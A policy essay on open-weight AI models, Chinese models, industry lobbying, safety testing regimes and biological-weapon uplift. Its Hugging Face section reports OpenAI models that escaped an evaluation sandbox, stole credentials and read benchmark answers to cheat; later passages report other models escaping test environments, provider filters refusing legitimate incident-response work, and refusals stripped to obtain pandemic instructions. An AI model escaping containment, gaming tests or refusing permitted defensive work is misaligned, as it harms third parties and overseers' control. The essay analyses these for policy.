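In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma compares Chinese models with the network equipment that Huawei sold around the world. Chinese state banks lent customers the money to buy it at prices that competitors could not match. American officials feared espionage, but Sharma says there is no publicly confirmed case in which a state used a Huawei backdoor to spy. But depending on the equipment proved expensive. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add another $3 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

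A supplier cannot turn off a downloaded model, but Sharma argues that users come to depend on the next release because an old model soon falls behind. Beijing's export-control proposal of October 2026 makes this a practical concern, since it could stop some future models from leaving China.

She also points to the chips, cloud services and training courses that China offers along with its models. Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" project in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek released one model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model appeared in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. A country that builds its systems and trains its engineers around Chinese products may find it expensive to switch to other suppliers.

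Sharma considers the dependence shallow so far. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in South-East Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. The danger would grow if users accumulated modified models, software and skills around one Chinese model family faster than they could switch away from it. She proposes that the United States offer good open models with affordable computing power and financing. She does not think a ban would win over developing countries, which adopt Chinese models partly to avoid depending on closed American ones.

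A ban would immediately cut American companies off from Chinese models, a loss that Beijing might otherwise impose later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A company that worries about dependence can prepare by testing an American alternative and keeping its software easy to move to another model. This would cost less than giving up the Chinese model now, but it would not help a country without the money or engineers to maintain two systems.

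### Revenue for American research

The commercial argument is that Chinese models reduce the subscription and API revenue with which OpenAI and Anthropic expect to recover their spending on data centres and training. Chan says that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the price, so some customers are switching. Kotasthane and colleagues foresee smaller research budgets, and Lambert also expects investors to provide less money because they will anticipate lower profits.

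Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Lambert agrees that they do, but welcomes the slowdown. He thinks cheaper models will spread AI through the economy, reduce the power of a few companies and give society more time to deal with new dangers. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies.

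Lost revenue becomes a national-security problem only if it weakens the American lead enough to matter militarily. That depends partly on where the money goes. When an American cloud company hosts Kimi on Nvidia chips, much of the payment stays in the United States, but it does not fund Anthropic's next model. The size of the loss also depends on how much cheaper the Chinese model is. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that most customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. His argument applies better to DeepSeek V4 Pro than to Kimi K3, which costs almost as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

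The commercial argument also applies to American open models. Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open can take customers from OpenAI too, yet the administration encourages American open models. To justify treating Chinese models differently, proponents have to show that the revenue helps Chinese developers catch up. Downloads alone bring in no revenue, but Sharma reports that Moonshot's paid API revenue tripled after the release of K3.

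The companies making the argument have a commercial interest in it. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national-security grounds while both planned to go public. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. The report does not necessarily contradict Amodei's post, since chip controls and action against distillation also restrict Chinese competitors. OpenAI said that both open and closed models have a role and called for a national framework.

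Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia, which led the resistance, sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent out servers. After the industry protested, the administration set aside its plans for sanctions and trade bans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

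## The case for leaving open-weight release unrestricted

Industry protested to the administration in two letters in July 2026. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for American start-ups, asked officials not to cut developers off from foreign open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published a broader defence of open weights.

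Opponents of restrictions argue that open weights already benefit businesses, hospitals and researchers. They say closed models can also fail or help criminals, even though a provider runs them. Because anyone can copy published weights across borders at almost no cost, they argue, a restriction mainly burdens the people who obey it. They conclude that the government should have to prove a release is dangerous before restricting it.

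According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), the start-ups' first principle is that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Although these companies lobbied hardest for access to Chinese models, they would let federal agencies set stricter rules for Chinese-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure.

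### The industry letter and its signatories

The signatories of Nvidia's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compare open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. They ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend distillation as a normal technique but want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying from closed models.

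The letter's 25 original signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, arguing that open models improve security, speed up innovation and support "sovereignty", meaning control over one's own technology. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the first list. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the same text, lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX as signatories, but not Anthropic. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories before it closed the list. That count is separate from the nearly 200 companies in the Little Tech Association and the more than 230 that joined an alliance for open security tools launched by Nvidia, according to The Decoder.

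The letter does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter as Washington weighs Chinese* points out, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models. OpenAI signed, although the New York Times reported that the company had lobbied for restrictions on Chinese competitors. The long list of signatories shows broad support for open weights in general, but not how many of those companies would defend access to Kimi K3.

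Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts the letters' lofty language and looks at what each company could gain. Nvidia needs other customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, and companies that run open models could be among the largest. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, would pay less for them. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models a company can offer. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the letters, though they do not make the claims false.

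### Cost, private hosting and adaptation

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, says companies adopt Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to fine-tune. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, gives the example of the delivery company DoorDash, which plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The saving is much smaller with Kimi K3 than with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

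The number of companies that rely on these savings is harder to establish. The start-ups' letter cites a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in which almost half of the companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Nobody has independently verified the survey, and Y Combinator signed the industry letter. A letter warning against Chinese models, published by Senator Cotton's office, cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build applications on them. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many companies could switch to another model. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the start-up Particle, who has a stake in the outcome, told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies "shut down immediately", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

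Private hosting keeps data with the organisation that owns it. The Little Tech Association cites rural hospitals, factories and defence suppliers, which handle medical records, industrial secrets and passwords. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, worries that a model might "phone home" with users' data. Any such transmission would come from the software around the weights, so a careful host has to check that software or isolate it from the network.

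Cotton's letter also cites two companies that adapted Chinese models, though he meant them as warnings. Airbnb built a chatbot on Qwen, and the programming company Cursor built a coding agent on Kimi. Neither had to train a large model from scratch. Cotton objects that defence contractors use Cursor's tools. Their use is a good reason to check the code the tools produce, but it also shows that Cursor could turn a general Chinese model into a product that demanding customers wanted.

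### Research on the models themselves

A researcher who uses a closed model through an API usually sees only its answers. With the weights, they can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Much of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is done this way. In comments to the US government in 2024, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that open weights let many more people work on safety than the few employed by AI companies.

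Open-weight models have since become very common in research, but most researchers use them as tools and do not study their safety. Access to the weights also does not reveal everything about a model. Nobody can read weights line by line like source code, so the letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker on this point.

### Competition and the power of a few companies

Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on the companies whose models Replit buys. The clearest evidence of such pressure is the price war that DeepSeek started in China in 2024, though OpenAI and Anthropic can still charge a premium. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly that wanted the government to remove its open competitors.

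Customers who depend on a single provider also risk losing access to its models. Gioino reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it, but they could have kept using an open-weight model they had downloaded. Five Democratic senators warned in August that such orders would push customers towards Chinese models, although Bresnick thinks price matters more.

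Open weights shift power but don't spread it evenly. The largest models need expensive servers, so cloud companies gain influence when others publish these models. A few laboratories also decide which large models to publish next.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Supporters of open weights often cite an attack on Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that its own models carried out the attack during an evaluation. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the models escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a benchmark. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they uploaded a dataset containing commands that one of Hugging Face's servers then ran. The models collected login credentials, used ordinary configuration errors to reach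 the main database, and read the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the security team then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team wanted AI agents to analyse the logs, which meant sending a model large amounts of real attack material.

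Hugging Face's team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in it left Hugging Face's systems.

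The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also credits GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the breach, but Hugging Face had detected it before turning to the Chinese model. The time saving is measured against the usual pace of such work, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 was better at the job than Claude would have been without the filters.

The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can give defenders urgent help that a provider's filters would block, and that running the model privately protects their logs. It is weaker evidence that the model had to be Chinese, because a sufficiently capable American open-weight model would have offered the same advantages. Providers could also solve the problem of refusals by giving vetted security teams access with fewer filters, but those teams would still have to send their logs to the provider.

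Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it runs the main library of open models and has engineers who can set up a very large model during an emergency. Few hospitals could do the same. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, draws the modest lesson that security teams should not assume their tools will accept real attack material. Teams could test this in advance.

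Sacks saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that American models refused to work on. Nobody has confirmed that claim. Even if it is accurate, attackers can also download Kimi K3 and use it without a provider's filter, so these examples cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

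### The 2024 federal report

The US government had considered many of these arguments two years earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on widely available model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on 30 July 2024. The report concluded that restrictions were not needed at that time, according to Fortune (2024), and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to respond.

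NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of that report, compares three policies. The first is for the government to restrict publication, for example through export controls, licences or staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access before the public. The second is continuous monitoring. The third is to leave developers alone or support openness through subsidies and government purchasing.

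NTIA accepted that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to obtain and keep useful technology from hostile countries. It weighed these benefits against slower safety research, less outside scrutiny and the chance that investment and talent would move abroad. It also noted that rules based on a model's size can miss harm, since people make sexual images of children with models far smaller than the government's threshold of 10 billion parameters (weights). Monitoring would preserve the benefits of open release while giving officials time to hire experts and learn which models needed a targeted response.

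The case for waiting rested partly on a lack of evidence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much specialised biological AI models would help someone design a weapon. Researchers have since run many more tests of models' biological abilities. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models regularly, which gives the government some of the capacity that NTIA wanted.

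The strongest open models also now come from China instead of the United States. One argument for restriction in 2024 was that China depended on American technology, including published American models, so withholding weights could slow it down. By late 2026, much of the borrowing is by American developers from Chinese models. NTIA also warned that if other capable countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, and China has kept publishing them.

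This strengthens NTIA's objection to restricting American developers alone, but it also weakens the case for monitoring. NTIA assumed that officials could get information from developers and act when they found a serious danger. If CAISI finds a serious danger in a Chinese model that is already public, it can warn people but cannot withdraw the weights. Monitoring works better when officials can test a model before its release, and Chinese developers have no duty to let an American agency do so.

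### Does restriction hand the field to others?

Supporters of openness often say that an American restriction would let competitors dominate the field. "Restriction" here could mean a limit on what American companies publish or on their use of Chinese models.

If a limit on American releases stopped Amazon and Nvidia from publishing weights, customers who wanted a strong downloadable model would have fewer American choices and would probably turn to Chinese ones. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla already sees the leading open models as "increasingly Chinese-built" (Fortune, 2026), and such a limit would accelerate that trend.

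The Little Tech Association argues that a US ban on using Chinese models would not stop them from spreading in other markets and would leave American start-ups with higher costs than their foreign rivals, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open*. But the ban would also create customers at home for American open models, so whether start-ups would suffer lasting damage depends on how good those models are. In the short term, at least, start-ups would have to pay to test replacements and switch to them.

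Neither version of the argument applies well to a rule that binds developers everywhere. If Moonshot and Amazon both had to withhold a dangerous model, neither would gain customers from the other's restraint. Such a rule would require Beijing's cooperation, and without that cooperation it would burden only American developers.

### What could replace the newest Chinese models

When the start-ups wrote their letter in July, no American open model matched Kimi K3. Ergo, the open model Amazon released in December, comes close to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro in office work and programming. A company that uses a Chinese model for customer service or routine programming could probably switch without losing much quality, if the price and licence suit it.

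Ergo is less suitable for computer-based scientific research. A laboratory that can use a closed model would do far better with one, but a laboratory that must keep its data on its own machines would be somewhat worse off without the Chinese model. Europe's Mistral Large 4 is further behind, though it could handle simpler work for a customer that wants neither an American nor a Chinese supplier.

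Older Chinese models are another substitute. If Beijing stopped new releases, companies could keep using the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they already have. Those copies would gradually fall behind newer models, which would matter more to a security team facing new kinds of attack than to a hotel answering guests' questions.

Replacing a fine-tuned model takes more work than replacing one used as published. The changes to its weights cannot be transferred directly to a model with a different design, so a company that switches has to repeat the training and check the results. The American alternative also depends heavily on Amazon, which could later keep its best models closed, as Meta did after popularising Llama.

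### Benefits that do not need the most dangerous models

People who favour limits on the most capable releases can accept most of these benefits but reply that the benefits come from models well below any dangerous level of capability. The industry letter partly supports this reply. Its signatories recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. DoorDash wants cheap models for routine analysis, and most downloads from Hugging Face are of models with less than a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K3. Much safety research also uses small models. NTIA also thought that limits on certain classes of models might have fewer drawbacks than broad limits.

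The reply that small open models are enough works well for cost, private hosting and most adaptation. It works less well for cyber defence, because security teams may need a model about as capable as the one used against them. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it could follow a sophisticated intrusion and would accept the attack logs. Competition at the top of the market also requires strong open models, since a small one does little to lower the price of Fable 5. And studying small models may not answer some research questions, such as how the most capable models behave when they detect that they are being tested.

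A limit could preserve more of these benefits if it depended on a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, rather than on general ability. A model that excels at programming might still be released under such a rule. But developers keep making ordinary models more capable, and a cheap model released in two years may contain as much knowledge of biology as the best closed model does now. Unless developers can keep that knowledge out, a limit that affects few users today would eventually cover models that many businesses rely on.

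## The case for the same safety tests on every model

Limits based on a specific danger require a way to measure it. Some writers want governments to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether it is open or closed, American or Chinese. In 2026 the United States set up a voluntary review that excludes open models, while the European Union began enforcing binding rules that cover many of them.

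### Market access for models that pass

Just Security proposes letting companies offer a model on the American market only if it passes tests for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. Testing would continue after release, and the government could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw that earlier tests missed. Just Security expects this to make the risk manageable, but does not say what result would count as failure. It cites the American government's preliminary tests of Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese open models can be tested. Those tests covered cyber capabilities, so they give little guidance on how to test for escape from human control.

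Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. CAISI might need to grow first, because Sanger (2026) describes it as a "bit player" and its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

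Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might be best, because all governments could accept its results. A Chinese developer might also be more willing to submit a model to such an agency than to an American one. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU and 20 other countries support an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation.

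Just Security also argues that China could hardly object to a test in principle. Any developer, foreign or domestic, must pass screening by China's internet regulator before offering a model to the Chinese public. But that screening mainly concerns political and other content, so passing it is not evidence that a model is safe in biology or cybersecurity.

### Degrees of release

Just Security's test has only two outcomes, admission to the market or exclusion. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that a model should become more widely available as the evidence of its safety improves. It describes four kinds of access but does not define numbered tiers or thresholds.

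| Access | What people outside the company get | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can copy the weights | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
| Vetted download | Approved researchers receive the weights and must keep them secure | Models above a danger threshold that have clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never hold its weights | Models that researchers need to study but whose weights are risky to share |
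| No release | Nothing | Models that no available method can release safely |

Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. A developer could present a "safety case", a structured argument that supports precise claims about a model's safety with evidence. A model would move towards restricted access if a test showed dangerous abilities, and could move towards open download if there were better safeguards or reliable ways to trace copies. The vetted download follows the example of UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive medical data.

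Publication can't be undone, so a cautious developer would begin with restricted access whenever the evidence was unclear. Downloads limited to vetted users are hard to contain, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA leaked after such a release. A sandbox avoids that problem but gives researchers less freedom to change the model and study its internal workings.

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for a common standard with two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights closed. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, and the two companies had not used the same test for it, so nobody could tell whether R1 was less dangerous than Opus 4.

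Even with a common test, experts might disagree about where to set the threshold. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon still required considerable expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and found their abilities limited, while RAND warned that general language models were quickly approaching expert performance. A regulator could therefore see a reason to act in RAND's report but only a reason to keep monitoring in the National Academies' report.

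### The American review

President Trump ordered the American review on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as companies that protect critical infrastructure. The review period therefore comes before this limited release, but not necessarily before the public one. The order rules out basing mandatory licences on the review, and its test does not cover biology.

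Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. He attributes the change partly to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials introduced that distinction in August, when they completed the framework for carrying out the review. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. During the review, a company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

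These details come from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House meetings. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. But the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials showed it to selected companies, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they largely left out open-source developers. Secrecy may suit a voluntary review of a few companies, but not Just Security's proposal, because a developer could not prepare for a secret standard or effectively challenge a decision based on one.

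Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it relies on companies that want good relations with Washington. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The advantage may be small, because American companies can also publish weights without a review, and developers of closed models can decline a review.

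### Why open models should face the review too

MacCarthy argues that the reasons for testing closed models apply equally to open ones. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt that model from testing just because anyone could download it. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

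A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. After someone removed the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His reply does not address the fact that a closed model's provider can add filters or suspend accounts after discovering a problem.

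Testers can remove a model's refusals and measure what it does without them. If the model still gives no useful help with a weapon, weak refusals matter little. If it does give such help, a company might safely sell access to it behind good filters but should not publish the weights. The same test can therefore lead to different decisions for open and closed models. This is consistent with judging a model by its danger, because publishing the weights removes some of the protections that limit that danger.

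MacCarthy wants Congress to require testing and to outlaw dangerous models that fail. He accepts that this ban would be hard to enforce outside the United States and sees cooperation with China as the solution. He thinks the United States could offer access to its market in return for Chinese cooperation on safety, and that it gives up this bargaining power by exempting open models.

### Proposals in Congress

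Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Moonshot is unlikely to give an American intelligence agency an unpublished model and details of its training.

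Anthropic has privately circulated a different draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require tests and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. This spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but it could exempt a smaller company whose model was just as dangerous.

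Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies could not shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so safety would depend more on testing the model before publication.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

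Under the EU AI Act, an open-source licence can exempt a provider from some documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

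The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. For Kimi K3, with about 104 billion active weights, the threshold would be reached at roughly 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

That is an ordinary amount of training data for a leading model, so Kimi K3 probably counts as posing systemic risk. If so, Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI.

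The Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of its requests for information in August, though the Commission has not named them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

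Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). European companies that use Chinese models have duties of their own. For example, a company that puts Qwen into a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, even though the model is open.

A European company that fine-tunes a Chinese model may become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The company's duties then cover only what it changed. Very few companies will fine-tune a large model that heavily, so most will not have these duties. But removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so a modification can make a model much more dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

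### When a developer publishes without a test

A developer such as Moonshot could decline every test and publish a model that would have failed. Testers might still be able to examine the model briefly before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service 11 days before it published the weights, so a government agency could have tested the model as an ordinary customer. But the agency could not have removed the model's safeguards in that time, and a developer can avoid such tests by launching the service and publishing the weights on the same day.

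Once a model's weights are published, testers don't need the developer's permission. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not sought special access from the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency is also testing several Chinese models. Testers can remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it for a dangerous task and repeat the tests when someone discovers a new technique. The developer of a closed model could prevent all of this by refusing access.

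A bad result could lead a government to bar companies from hosting or using the model, though existing copies would remain. Moonshot would lose licence fees from American hosts, which gives it some reason to take the test. DeepSeek would lose less, because it does not charge other companies to host its models.

The results would still help defenders, particularly against cyberattacks. If a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a company can run the same model on its own code and repair the flaws it finds. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such searches and distribute the repairs. Test results can also help hosts decide which requests to filter, and help governments estimate what the developer's next model may be able to do.

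Defenders would have more trouble acting on a warning in biology than in software. A test might identify which laboratory steps a model helps with most, and DNA suppliers could then check related orders more closely. But the testers would have to share those details privately to avoid guiding attackers. Biological defences also take much longer to build than software repairs, so a test before release is worth more in biology.

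## Whether open weights raise the risk of a biological attack

The dispute over open weights and biological weapons is about marginal risk. For a single year, it is

added expected harm = A × (p₁ − p₀) × H + E × p₁ × H.

A is the number of attacks people would attempt without the model. Their chance of success is p₀ without it and p₁ with it. E is the number of attempts by people who would not have tried without the model. H is the harm from one successful attack. Greenblatt's estimate has much the same structure, except that he combines everything other than H into one figure, the rise in the yearly chance of a pandemic.

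The following numbers are invented and only show how the calculation works. Suppose that without the model, somebody attempts an attack every two years (A = 0.5) and has a 1 per cent chance of success. The model raises that chance to 1.5 per cent and leads to one extra attempt per decade (E = 0.1). A successful attack kills 100,000 people. The release then adds

0.5 × (0.015 − 0.010) × 100,000 + 0.1 × 0.015 × 100,000 = 250 + 150 = 400 expected deaths a year.

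Now suppose that another developer had already published a slightly weaker model. Because of it, people already make 0.58 attempts a year, each with a 1.4 per cent chance of success. The same release now adds

0.58 × (0.015 − 0.014) × 100,000 + 0.02 × 0.015 × 100,000 = 58 + 30 = 88 expected deaths a year.

Expected deaths after the release are 900 a year in both cases. If only the later developer had withheld its weights, 88 fewer people would die each year on average. If both had done so, the figure would be 400. Two people can therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether publication matters, because one looks at a single release and the other looks at the whole series.

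A beginner and a trained virologist have different chances of success, so a full estimate would repeat the calculation for each group. It would also need a larger H if the model helped someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Nobody has good figures for A or E. Companies that run closed models see some suspicious requests, as Anthropic did in 2026, but nobody can count the requests people make to models running on their own machines.

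Researchers have focused on the difference between p₁ and p₀, and usually on small parts of it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, defines uplift as what a model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources, so a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and diagnosing what has gone wrong in an experiment. Kim cites this test, in which o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that o3 did so even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

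VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a newer language model, therefore treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

Whether models outperform experts depends on the task. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which models had to find and correct serious errors in 108 published laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave the same test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42 per cent, and every model in the comparison, including o3, scored lower. The same models all beat the human average of 40 per cent on a set of 350 virology questions.

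These scores also don't measure how much a person would gain from using the model. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI or from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English or philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer programming tasks, each person either with language models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, and those with model access could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

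Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison somewhat favours the novices. All the work was done on computers, with no laboratory work.

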